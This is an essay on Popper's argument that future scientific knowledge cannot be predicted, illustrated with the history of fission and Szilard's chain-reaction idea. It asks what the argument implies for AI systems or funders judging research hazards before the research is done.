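# Whether the future growth of knowledge can be predicted, and what follows for judging research hazards in advance

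## Judging a line of research before anyone has explored it

Whether anyone can predict the growth of knowledge is a problem in the philosophy of science and the philosophy of history. Discoveries change what people can do, so predicting a society's future seems to require predicting its science. Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Vienna-born philosopher of science, argued that nobody can do this, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. He was writing about theories of history, but his argument also applies to the *hazard judgment*, a claim made before anyone explores a line of research about whether it could lead to catastrophic harm. Funders and governments have reason to want such judgments, and may look to an AI system trained on much of the scientific literature to provide them. If Popper is right, it may be impossible for any system to do so.

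### Rutherford, Szilard and fission

The best-known case comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), an account signed only "A. F." that *Nature* published five days later, described hopes of getting power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine", a phrase people still quote. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable from London dated 11 September and printed in the Otago Daily Times, also uses the word "moonshine", so A. F. did not invent it. Versions of the rest of the remark differ. In one, Rutherford limited his verdict to the means and knowledge of the time, which makes it an assessment of existing methods. In another, he thought that commercial control of atomic energy was unlikely ever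 to come, which is a prediction about what physicists would later learn.

Rutherford was right about the machine under discussion. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built an apparatus that fired fast protons into light elements, and a lithium nucleus hit by a proton could break into two alpha particles (helium nuclei). Each break-up released more energy than the proton had brought in, but most protons broke no nuclei, and accelerating them all took far more energy than the few break-ups released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in its context.

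Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times*. The speech's confidence annoyed him, according to his biographer William Lanouette in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014): "how do you know what someone could think up?" A nucleus repels Rutherford's positively charged protons, but it doesn't repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified in 1932 and which carry no charge. Szilard reasoned that if an atom of some element split and released two neutrons when it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms and release four, and so on. With a critical mass of the element, enough packed together that neutrons would meet atoms before they escaped, the process would sustain itself and might drive a power station or a bomb. The idea came within weeks of the speech, though the exact day is uncertain. The American Nuclear Society's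 *Anniversary* gives 12 September, the day Szilard read the newspaper, while Lanouette says in the interview that Szilard walked around Bloomsbury for "a week or two" first.

When Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, he had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed. The British authorities kept the patent secret at his request and published it only in 1949. The historian who writes The Nuclear Secrecy Blog examined it and found that it describes no bomb and barely describes a reactor. Its main scheme passes neutrons between carbon and beryllium by way of a "dineutron", a bound pair of neutrons that no experiment had shown to exist, and the chain does not multiply. In a second scheme, beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, so the chain would multiply, but each step consumes energy instead of releasing it. A claim that Szilard removed from the final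 text came closer to a workable design, with uranium and thorium as examples, but even there he did not expect the nuclei to split. On this reading, a colleague who dismissed the patent in 1934 would not have been mistaken.

Physicists were already experimenting with uranium, the element Szilard needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding it with neutrons in 1934 and took the products for new elements heavier than uranium, as Pearson (2015) recounts in *On the belated discovery of fission*. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, showed that one of the products was barium, a far lighter element. They submitted their paper on 22 December, and it appeared on 6 January 1939. By then Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out that the uranium nucleus had wobbled like a drop of liquid and broken in two. Pearson calls fission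 "totally unexpected", and Szilard used nearly the same words in a letter of 25 January 1939, reproduced in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*. Pearson contrasts fission with the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted long before anyone detected them.

Szilard foresaw the danger by having the idea of a self-multiplying neutron reaction. In August 1933 nobody could have warned that such a reaction might make a bomb, because nobody had thought of it yet. By the time Szilard could state the warning, he had already made that part of the discovery. If the case is typical, nobody can give a funder such warnings in advance without doing the research itself.

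Szilard's case may not be typical, and it is not even a clean instance, because he foresaw a bomb without foreseeing fission. He made a *conditional prediction*, which says what will happen if certain conditions hold. He predicted that if some element emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, a chain reaction is possible. For five years nobody knew whether any element met that condition. The prediction gave other physicists little reason for alarm in that time, but, as The Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, it meant that Szilard had no catching up to do when news of fission arrived from Berlin. He had identified which future finding would be dangerous without knowing how, or whether, anyone would make it.

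### The question put to an AI system

Today, a funder, laboratory or government must decide whether to approve, restrict or refuse a proposed research programme before it starts. Its officials give the proposal to an AI system and ask whether the work, or anything that grows out of it, could produce something catastrophic, such as a weapon or an organism able to harm very large numbers of people. Language models already scan biology preprints for dangerous content, tens of thousands at a time, but preprints report findings, and an unexplored programme has none to scan.

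Funders do have procedures for similar cases. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out a two-step check. The first step is a screen that takes minutes and flags proposals involving pathogens known to cause epidemics, modifications that could make a pathogen more dangerous, or biological agents with unknown risks that might harm large populations. Flagged proposals then go to a detailed assessment, with four questions that must be answered before the project is funded. A competent reader, human or machine, can compare a proposal with the epidemic pathogens and worrying modifications that biologists have already described, but has nothing to compare it with when an agent's risks are unknown. An unexplored research programme consists largely of unknowns of that sort.

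Research has to be judged early because nobody can withdraw a finding once other people know it. Ten days after Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared, Frisch submitted an experiment that confirmed it. Chodos's *December 1938* records that Meitner wanted no part in the atomic bomb, and others built it without her. Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949, but the secrecy prevented nothing, because the chemists in Berlin didn't need the patent to find barium. After a discovery, a government can still guard materials and equipment, but it can no longer ensure that nobody knows. Refusing research early can also mean losing its benefits. Fission also led to nuclear reactors, and Meitner helped build Sweden's first. Answering "possibly" to every proposal doesn't help anyone decide which research to refuse.

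Suppose a foundation had asked the question about uranium in 1935. Fermi's team had dropped the subject, but groups in Paris and Berlin wanted to keep bombarding the element with neutrons. An assessor who had read everything in print would have found Rutherford's remark and a rule, accepted by almost every nuclear physicist, that a neutron can knock nothing heavier than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. George Gamow's theory of how particles escape from nuclei supported the rule. Pearson reports that, under this theory, uranium struck by a slow neutron is 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into equal halves as to eject an alpha particle. The assessor would also have found one published suggestion to the contrary, by the chemist Ida Noddack, that Fermi's uranium might have broken into large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion but did not act on it.

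The best-informed assessor in 1935 would therefore have judged the programme harmless, and could have attached a number to that judgment. The judgment would have been wrong about a reaction that had already taken place in Fermi's apparatus. The calculation depended on the assumption that the neutron strikes one cluster of particles and leaves the rest of the nucleus undisturbed. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed instead that the whole nucleus shares the energy, and the tiny number does not follow if he is right.

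Estimating a probability also doesn't settle what to do. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, writers on AI risk retell the story. Isidor Rabi asks Fermi about the prospect of a chain reaction, and Fermi calls it a remote possibility. When pressed, Fermi puts it at 10 percent, which Rabi does not consider remote.

### Impossible in practice and impossible in principle

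The imagined assessor of 1935 fails, and it matters whether the prediction was impossible in practice or in principle. A prediction is impossible in practice when the predictor lacks the data, computing power, time or ingenuity to make it. It is impossible in principle when no amount of these would help, because the task contradicts itself or a law of nature forbids it. Listing the first hundred million prime numbers was impossible in practice in Newton's day, but naming the largest one is impossible in principle because no largest prime exists.

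Much of the failure to foresee fission was practical. Two of Fermi's collaborators, Emilio Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, later suggested that fission could have been discovered as early as 1935. By 1936 physicists had a formula for nuclear masses from which they could have deduced that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, which is enormous for a single nucleus, but nobody seems to have realized this until after the discovery. Pearson thinks that Bohr and his colleague Fritz Kalckar might well have predicted fission if they had treated the nucleus as a vibrating liquid drop. A faster and more thorough reader than any physicist of the time could perhaps have combined these ideas, and AI systems may turn out to be roughly that kind of reader.

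But that reader would then have had the theory of fission, having done on paper, before the experiment, what Meitner and Frisch did over Christmas 1938. Greater ability brings the answer sooner by bringing the discovery sooner. Whether this escapes Popper's argument depends on what the funder wanted. A theoretical discovery gives warning before the laboratory work begins, but not before the dangerous idea exists. An AI system that answers the question by working out the hazard has itself produced a finding that nobody can withdraw.

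### Four things one might predict

"Predicting future knowledge" can mean several things, and an argument against one of them need not apply to the others. A *content prediction* states what a future discovery will be. Someone who had written in 1933 that uranium nuclei split on absorbing a neutron would have made one. Predicting that there is something to find is much easier. *Atomic Transmutation* did this when it predicted that future experiments were certain to show the neutron to be "a very powerful weapon of research". This was correct, but no reader could have inferred fission from it.

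One can also predict the date of a discovery. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist named Holsten finds out how to tap the energy of the atom in 1933, through what Wells calls "induction, intuition, and luck". The American Nuclear Society treats the match with Szilard's year as a coincidence. This is surely right, because Wells had a year but no mechanism, and one correct date in a novel is no evidence of a method. Finally, one can predict an amount. A statistician in 1934 might have estimated how many new radioactive substances laboratories would report the following year by extending the counts of earlier years, without understanding the physics.

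Popper's argument appears to be about the content of future knowledge, and different kinds of hazard judgment depend on that content to very different degrees. A funder who learns that a programme will produce forty papers a year, or that something surprising will turn up within a decade, has learned very little about whether it could lead to a weapon. Knowing what the papers will contain would settle the matter, but Popper thought nobody could know that in advance. Szilard's conditional prediction falls between these two cases, since it needed one new idea but not the discovery that later made the idea work.

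### Historicism

Popper's target was *historicism*, his name for the view that social science can predict the course of history from its laws, patterns or trends. His chief example was Marx, who held that history moves by necessity towards a fixed end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that Popper thought the view appealed to people because success in predicting eclipses had made them hope to predict revolutions in the same way. Popper thought this hope was mistaken, because history obeys no laws that would support unconditional predictions and because human actions have consequences that nobody foresees. He also thought historicism was dangerous. In Austria he had seen Marxists accept the rise of fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism, and he believed that confidence about where history is going encourages centralised control and attempts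 to plan a whole society at once. His five-statement argument about future ideas was meant to refute historicism outright.

That argument comes next, then its extension to any predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own results, and then the proposal to use probabilities instead. The kinds of hazard judgment follow one at a time, from limits based on physical law to dangers that nobody has yet described.

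## Popper's short argument that future ideas cannot be predicted

Popper did not think that the main text of *The Poverty of Historicism* refuted historicism. In the preface to the 1957 edition he wrote that its arguments, which he had developed by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method that bore no fruit. He had since found a refutation, he added, and it was a matter of strict logic. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post that turns the preface against forecasts of humanity's far future, quotes his outline at length. It consists of five statements:

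1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method lets us predict "the future growth of our scientific knowledge".
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived, and historicism collapses.

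Popper expected everyone to grant the first statement, even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions. He called the second, on which the rest of the argument depends, the decisive step. He defended it in one line, saying that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post based on an old paperback of the book, illustrates this by arguing that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found his line convincing in itself but admitted that it was not a logical proof, for which he relied on a separate, formal argument about whether a predictor can predict its own results.

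McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the step from the two premises to the third statement with Thomas Malthus, who predicted from finite resources and a growing population that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. The starvation did not come, because people learned to grow more food, manage land better and limit births. The example shows how new knowledge can make a forecast wrong if the forecast leaves it out. It supports the second statement less well, since a contemporary of Malthus could have guessed that farmers would keep raising their yields, as they had for decades, even without knowing how they would do it.

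McDonough also traces the second statement to Popper's indeterminism. Popper contrasted clocks, which are orderly and dependable, with clouds, which are not, and thought the world is more like a cloud than Newtonian physics had suggested. His indeterminism may explain why he found the statement obvious, but the short argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose the world did run like a clock, and a physicist could compute everything that anyone would ever write. To predict the theories of the next century, she would have to compute their text, and then she would have the theories. Popper subtitled the book containing his formal proof *An Argument for Indeterminism*, which suggests he meant indeterminism to follow from the limits of prediction, not the other way round.

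### What Popper did not exclude

Popper limited his argument against prediction to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of a precisely specified tax cut, from which one might predict economic growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes.

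With this restriction, the third statement is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the parts of future history that new knowledge will affect. But Popper concedes less than this suggests, because nobody can be sure in advance which parts those are. A forecast that a city will grow by a tenth in twenty years seems to involve no science, but the invention of a vaccine or a bomb could change the outcome. Forecasters can be confident that a forecast is exempt from the argument only if they are already confident that no discovery will interfere with it. Conditional predictions avoid this difficulty by making the absence of interference one of their conditions.

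Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, objected that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but is not a different kind of problem, so if Popper's argument allows climate forecasts, it should also allow forecasts about AI. The writer of the post against longtermism replies that climate forecasts use physical laws, whereas forecasts about AI extend trends, and trends can stop. This reply is incomplete, because the amount of carbon dioxide people will emit in 2080 depends partly on energy technologies that nobody has invented, and it cannot be calculated from physical laws. Those laws can be used to predict only the warming that would follow from a stated path of emissions. A climate forecast for 2100 is therefore a conditional prediction, which Popper's argument permits. A forecast about AI could also be conditional,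 but it would have to state its conditions and give some reason to think that the outcome follows from them.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known form in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, two people in the Old Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

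The story gives a reason that Popper's one line lacks. Predicting a wholly new concept requires stating it, and stating it is the same act as introducing it. MacIntyre limits the claim to what he calls "radical conceptual innovation". The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs that the book identifies. The others are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, that their choices depend on one another as moves in a game do, and that small accidents can have large effects. MacIntyre was attacking managers and officials who claim authority on the ground that social science lets them predict how people will behave. He agreed that people can plan and predict a good deal, and that they need to in order to live well, but he thought the managers' claims required far more predictive ability than that.

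MacIntyre had earlier made a more sweeping case in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that the things social scientists study do not have. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position on the grounds that it would make social science impossible. Popper's argument does not have this consequence, because it still allows conditional predictions. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but thought that it did not need to appeal to unpredictability. In his view, many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves helps to make those events what they are. If so, a forecaster may need the terms in which people will later understand themselves, and when nobody has those terms yet, the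 forecaster is in the position of MacIntyre's prophet of the wheel.

MacIntyre's example of the wheel may suit his argument too well, because a wheel is so simple that describing one comes close to knowing how to make it. With more complicated things, the description may be the smallest part of the work. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines, but nobody credits him with inventing the aeroplane. Szilard thought of a chain reaction more than five years before the discovery of fission. The prediction in MacIntyre's story is useless as a warning because it comes no earlier than the invention. But when an idea comes years before the means to carry it out, people have time to act on it, even though somebody had to have the idea first.

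Two later writers restated the argument for general readers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from good existing explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had never conceived of nuclear power, so they did not even consider it unlikely. Popper drew the line differently, using "prophecy" for forecasts that state no conditions. An eclipse forecast that states no conditions is therefore a prophecy in Popper's sense but a prediction in Deutsch's, because celestial mechanics explains why the eclipse will happen.

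Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, retells the story of the wheel in *The Black Swan* (2007) and connects it with a theorem of probability, the law of iterated expectations. Roughly, if I expect that I will come to expect something, then I already expect it. In symbols,

E[ E(X | what I learn later) ] = E(X),

where E(X) is my present expectation of a quantity X. Suppose I think today that there is a 30 percent chance of rain on Friday. The chances I might assign on Thursday evening, once I have seen the clouds, must average out to 30 percent. If I were sure that Thursday's figure would be 80 percent, I would have reason to say 80 percent now.

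The theorem is exact, but it proves less than Popper wanted. It rules out knowing in which direction, on average, one's opinion will move, but one can still be nearly certain that it will move a long way. An assessor can coherently give a research programme a 5 percent chance of leading to a weapon and also expect that figure to be close to either 0 or 100 in ten years. The theorem also requires X to be something the assessor can already describe, so it does not cover ideas that nobody has had. Whether probabilities can cover those ideas is a separate problem.

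### Is the premise true by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* accuses Popper of a simple fallacy. He uses "future knowledge" to mean knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, so by definition nobody has any of it now. But the definition doesn't tell us which theories are future knowledge, or whether any are. If someone today correctly works out a theory that textbooks will contain in 2060, that theory stops counting as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know the right answers to some of the exam questions, because it is impossible to know an answer you don't know. The professor's reason is a truism, and it doesn't rule out a student knowing every answer.

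This criticism is correct for a complete content prediction, which states everything the future theory will state and gives adequate grounds for it. Anyone who has such a prediction already has the theory, and no experiment could show otherwise. Popper partly concedes the point by making his claim conditional on there being such a thing as growing knowledge. Logic cannot settle whether knowledge will keep growing in ways that nobody foresees, though the history of science makes it very likely. Mises Wire accepts this and offers to bet that things we don't know now will influence the course of history, but it objects to Popper's claim to have proved it by logic.

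A defender of Popper can accept that the argument is a truism and keep most of what matters in it. A truism can still show that a plan won't work, and this one shows that we can't plan to learn what a discovery will be before anyone makes it, as happened with fission. The remaining empirical claim, that a good deal of future knowledge will surprise us, is strong enough to cast doubt on most large-scale forecasts of history.

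Mises Wire raises a second objection. Even if we cannot know every important development to come, we might still know some of them, and the fall of capitalism might be one. The article mentions an obvious Popperian rejoinder but leaves readers to work out both the rejoinder and its flaw. The rejoinder is presumably that an unforeseen discovery might prevent the fall of capitalism, as discoveries prevented the famine Malthus forecast. The flaw is presumably that this possibility has to be shown for each forecast. We can know that no discovery will prevent the next solar eclipse without knowing what the discoveries will be. The Marxist would need to show that the fall of capitalism is similarly insensitive to what people learn, which is a lot to show, but the short argument does not prove it impossible.

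### Knowing a theory and knowing something about it

Some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "predicting future knowledge". We can know that someone will find a drug that cures a disease without knowing which drug it will be. Popper's line is plainly true when "what we shall know only tomorrow" means the specific discovery, such as which drug works. But the second statement, read literally, rules out predicting "the future growth of our scientific knowledge", which includes predicting that a cure will be found as well as predicting what it will be.

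MacIntyre's story depends on the same ambiguity, because the Stone Age prophet could predict the wheel in more or less detail. He might predict that someone will find an easier way to move heavy loads. He might add that the new device will roll. Or he might describe a disc that turns on an axle fixed to the load. He has invented the wheel only if he gives the last description. The remark about rolling contains part of the invention, perhaps the best part, and there is no sharp point at which a hint becomes a design. But the prediction about heavy loads contains none of it, and it could still help a chief decide whether to build a wider road.

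Mises Wire gives the real example of people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. They predicted what the device would do and left open how it would do it. The article presents this as the usual reply to Popper, but describes its own argument about definitions as more direct. The usual reply is more useful for judging research because it shows that a prediction about a future invention can be definite, and turn out true or false, without the predictor having invented anything. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), a philosopher's reconsideration of Popper's case, cites a 1975 paper by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that defends social prediction along related lines, by stressing what type of future knowledge is in question.

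The prediction "someone will invent a machine that flies" would not have helped an engineer build one, and a general in 1850 could not have learned from it when to expect aircraft or what they could carry. The details of aviation and nuclear physics mattered enormously to the history of the twentieth century, and no description by function would have supplied them. A supporter of Popper may therefore fairly answer that such predictions are too vague to matter for his thesis about history. This answer is less effective when the question is whether a line of research is dangerous, because danger is a matter of function. "Could this work lead to something that kills millions of people?" specifies an effect but no mechanism, so a yes or no answer need not include the content of any future theory.

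Popper's argument does not rule out predictions by function, but they still need evidence of some other kind, such as an example in nature or a physical law that permits the thing predicted. That evidence is often poor. For centuries alchemists predicted that someone would find a way to turn lead into gold by chemical means. Their prediction had the same form as the one about flying machines, but it was false. People who predicted flight had better reasons, since birds are heavier than air and fly.

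### Neptune and the missing elements

Some successful predictions specified far more than function. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. In Paris, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, received Le Verrier's letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the calculated position. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, found gaps, and in 1871 described in detail three elements that should fill them. He expected one, which he called eka-silicon, to have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists found all three within fifteen years, and eka-silicon, now called germanium, matched his figures closely.

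Popper's defenders can reply, as they could about the imagined reader who deduces fission, that Le Verrier did not predict the discovery of Neptune but made it at his desk, and Galle checked the result. This reply fails as it stands, because on the morning of 23 September nobody knew that the planet existed. Le Verrier later used the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from what astronomers had calculated, and in 1859 he proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun, perhaps a planet. Astronomers searched for decades for this planet, which they named Vulcan, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Before anyone looked, the reasoning for Vulcan was about as good as the reasoning for Neptune.

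So a person can state something in full, and with good reason, before science accepts it. This is a counterexample to Popper's claim if "anticipate" has its ordinary meaning. It is especially awkward for Popper because he held that all scientific theories are conjectures. As Mises Wire notes, Popper used "knowledge" to mean roughly what people accept as part of science or mathematics, and Le Verrier anticipated knowledge in that sense.

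The argument still holds if it is about ideas instead of knowledge. Le Verrier's letter contained the idea of Neptune before Galle confirmed it, but nobody could have stated that idea in full before anyone had it. This claim is weaker than Popper's second statement. It allows us to predict a discovery whenever existing theories already imply it, though we can be wrong when the theories are wrong, as with Vulcan. Many such discoveries may also go unpredicted, because people rarely work out all the consequences of what they know. For example, physicists could have deduced the energy of fission from their formula for nuclear masses, but they missed it.

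Mendeleev's table also shows the limits of this kind of prediction. He could identify a gap only where there were known elements on each side of it. He described germanium before anyone found it, but his 1871 table had no column for the noble gases, so he had no reason to expect argon. When Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced argon in the 1890s, he suspected at first that it was a form of nitrogen. An assessor who reasons from existing theory should expect a similarly mixed record, because the theory will not show where a whole category is missing.

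### From new ideas to the course of history

Even if nobody can predict new ideas, it takes a further step to conclude that nobody can predict history. Herbert Marcuse, a Frankfurt School philosopher who drew heavily on Marx, attacked this step when he reviewed Popper's book in Partisan Review (1959). He agreed that knowledge has strongly influenced history, but argued that it has done so only as *accepted* knowledge, when it met a society's needs and capabilities. Those needs and capabilities, he said, are observable as trends and tendencies, and they are the basis for historical prediction. On this view, a historian needs to know what a society is ready to use but doesn't need to foresee inventions.

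Marcuse's point has some merit. Societies have ignored many workable inventions, and the British authorities who kept Szilard's patent secret did not build a reactor from it. But a society can only choose, according to its needs, among ideas that somebody has already had. Governments had always wanted more powerful weapons, yet nobody in 1935 could have inferred from this that the next one would come from uranium. New ideas also change what a society needs and can do, so the trends Marcuse relies on partly result from discoveries. His point works best over short periods, when the relevant ideas are already known and the only uncertainty is who will adopt them.

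Marcuse also complained, in a passage headed *Historical Laws*, that Popper had constructed the position he was attacking. "Historicism" was already the settled name in German philosophy for the view that each historical culture is unique and has equal standing, and neither prediction nor historical law was central to it. Marcuse often could not tell who had held the doctrine Popper was attacking, and he called the announcement of its collapse premature. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) makes a similar complaint about Popper's treatment of Marx, whose work it describes as a mixture of sociology, economic theory, historical description and the analysis of institutions, though it also notes that Marx said he was looking for capitalism's laws of motion. These criticisms count against Popper's reading of other thinkers but don't affect his argument, which applies to anyone who claims to predict history.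 *Revisiting Popper* says that he was certainly right on the general point, and that sociology and economics cannot provide theories that predict large historical change.

A more interesting difficulty is that Popper's argument itself depends on large-scale predictions about history, the kind he wanted to forbid. His premise that knowledge strongly influences history is a generalization about how societies develop. To reach a conclusion about the future, he needs it to remain true, and he needs knowledge to keep growing. But a civilization could stagnate or forget most of what it knew, and the argument would then rule out no predictions about it. Popper can reply that he predicts only that new ideas will come and will matter, not what they will be. He can also make the whole argument conditional on the growth of knowledge, as his one-line defence already is. Either reply succeeds, but it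 commits him to accepting some general statements about the future of knowledge. He then has to explain why others, about how fast it will grow or in which fields, are unacceptable.

McDonough finds a different gap. The first statement is about human knowledge in general, while the second is about predicting scientific knowledge by "rational or scientific methods". Marx claimed to have a science of history, so the argument applies to him. Oswald Spengler, whose *Decline of the West* treats cultures as organisms that grow old and die, claimed to grasp a culture's destiny by a kind of intuition, and McDonough concludes that Popper's argument does not refute him. This seems logically right, but then the argument would also not apply to an experienced biologist who has a bad feeling about a proposal and can't say why. She may be worth listening to if her earlier feelings have a good record, but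 without one the funder can't tell her intuition from a guess.

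## Whether any predictor, human or machine, can foretell its own results

Popper had a second argument, which he regarded as the proof that his one-line defence lacked. It concerns *self-prediction*, a predictor's attempt to work out its own future results before it reaches them. Popper claimed that no scientific predictor can do this, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine" (1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*). He gave a talk on the argument to the British Society for the History of Science on 15 November 1948. The guide to his papers in the Online Archive of California lists his article "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) as an expanded version of the talk. He reworked the argument in sections 20 to 24 of *The Open Universe* (1982).

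The physicist in the earlier example lives in a deterministic world and computes the next century's theories. She and her computer are part of that world, so her computation has to include them. The formal argument is about whether she could finish it in time.

### A machine asked about itself

Popper argued against what he called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that anyone who knew the laws of nature and the present state of the world precisely enough could calculate any future event in as much detail as they liked. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence able to do this, now known as Laplace's demon. Popper's version of the demon meets four conditions, which Izolda Takács quotes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*: it knows all the universal laws of physics, it can carry out all the relevant mathematics and logic, it is a physical thing, and it belongs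 to the system it is meant to predict. The last two conditions make it an *embedded predictor*, whose calculations are events in the world and take time.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two identical machines, A and B. At noon, each receives the laws of physics, a complete description of the other's state, and an instruction to predict what the other will print.

1. A and B start in the same state with the same task, so they go through the same steps.
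2. Each step takes some time. Suppose A prints its answer at 12:40.
3. B then also prints its answer at 12:40.
4. A's answer therefore comes too late to be a prediction, even if it describes B's answer perfectly.
5. Making A faster doesn't help, because B is a copy of A and speeds up with it.
6. B's results are the same as A's own, so A cannot predict its own results either.

Popper concluded that a predictor that tries to foretell its own results can reach them only after the event. Predictor A can still work out a good deal about machine B in advance, such as that B will still be running at 12:30 and will print in black ink, but it cannot get the whole answer early.

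The 1950 paper also uses a regress that Popper named after Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write up the first day of his life. To predict itself completely, a machine has to predict itself making the prediction, then predict itself predicting that, and so on. The obstacle is time, because the machine's state keeps changing while it calculates. A machine can contain a full description of itself, as Svozil shows in *Undecidability everywhere?*. A finite description cannot include itself as a part, but a machine can store a compressed code for its own design, and John von Neumann showed that an automaton with such a blueprint can build a perfect copy of itself.

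Another argument in the 1950 paper relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Popper argued that a machine therefore cannot work out at noon whether it will be able to settle, at one o'clock, a certain question about the consistency of its own information. This is the weakest part of his case, because an engineer could rebuild the machine to return an error message whenever it meets such a question, and the machine could then easily predict that message.

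Popper also drew on the work of Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine that follows a finite table of rules and can do any calculation a clerk could do with pencil and paper. If scientific prediction is a calculation of this sort, a result about machines also applies to human scientists who predict by scientific methods.

Popper then extended the result from one predictor to a society of them. Laboratories and computers that exchange findings form a single large predictor, whose results are everything that any of them will find. A fast laboratory may foresee what a slow one will publish, but the society as a whole cannot list all its future findings before making them. This step was meant to support the second of the five statements.

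The proof does not fully support the statement. Popper acknowledged in *The Open Universe* that he had shown only that nobody inside the world can predict it *completely*. He added that the world might still be fully determined for someone who sees it from outside, perhaps God. But a Marxist who forecasts the fall of capitalism does not claim to predict everything, and neither does a funder who asks whether one programme could lead to a weapon. The proof leaves open whether a predictor inside the world can answer a single question correctly and in time.

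The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future. He also picked out a separate argument in the book, which applies even when the system contains no predictor, as in forecasts of turbulence. A determinist must be able to work out how accurately to measure the present in order to predict the future with a chosen accuracy. Popper used a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to show that this is sometimes impossible, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large one later. Maynard Smith noted that Popper could now appeal to the mathematics of chaos.

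### A device built to disagree

A stronger argument uses a single event that an embedded predictor will get wrong, however powerful the predictor is. Takács adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent machine called SIP9000 stands in front of a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. It knows exactly how the box works and has unlimited computing power, and the universe is deterministic. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to record its prediction. A simple circuit, the "Negator", detects which button SIP9000 presses and lights the other bulb. SIP9000 knows about the circuit, but whichever button it presses will still be wrong.

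*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* describes a machine that receives a prediction of its own output and outputs the opposite digit, and points out that such a machine can be built even if determinism is true. Let P be the prediction and A the output, each either 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the machine ensures that A = 1 − P. Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so any prediction the machine receives is wrong.

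A two-way outcome can relate to a prediction in four ways. The box could light the red bulb whatever SIP9000 predicts, or the blue bulb whatever it predicts, and then SIP9000 would have one correct answer. The box could also light whichever bulb SIP9000 predicts, and then both answers would be correct. A correct prediction is impossible only if the box always lights the bulb that SIP9000 did not predict. Astronomers can predict the position of Jupiter because their calculations don't affect its orbit enough to matter.

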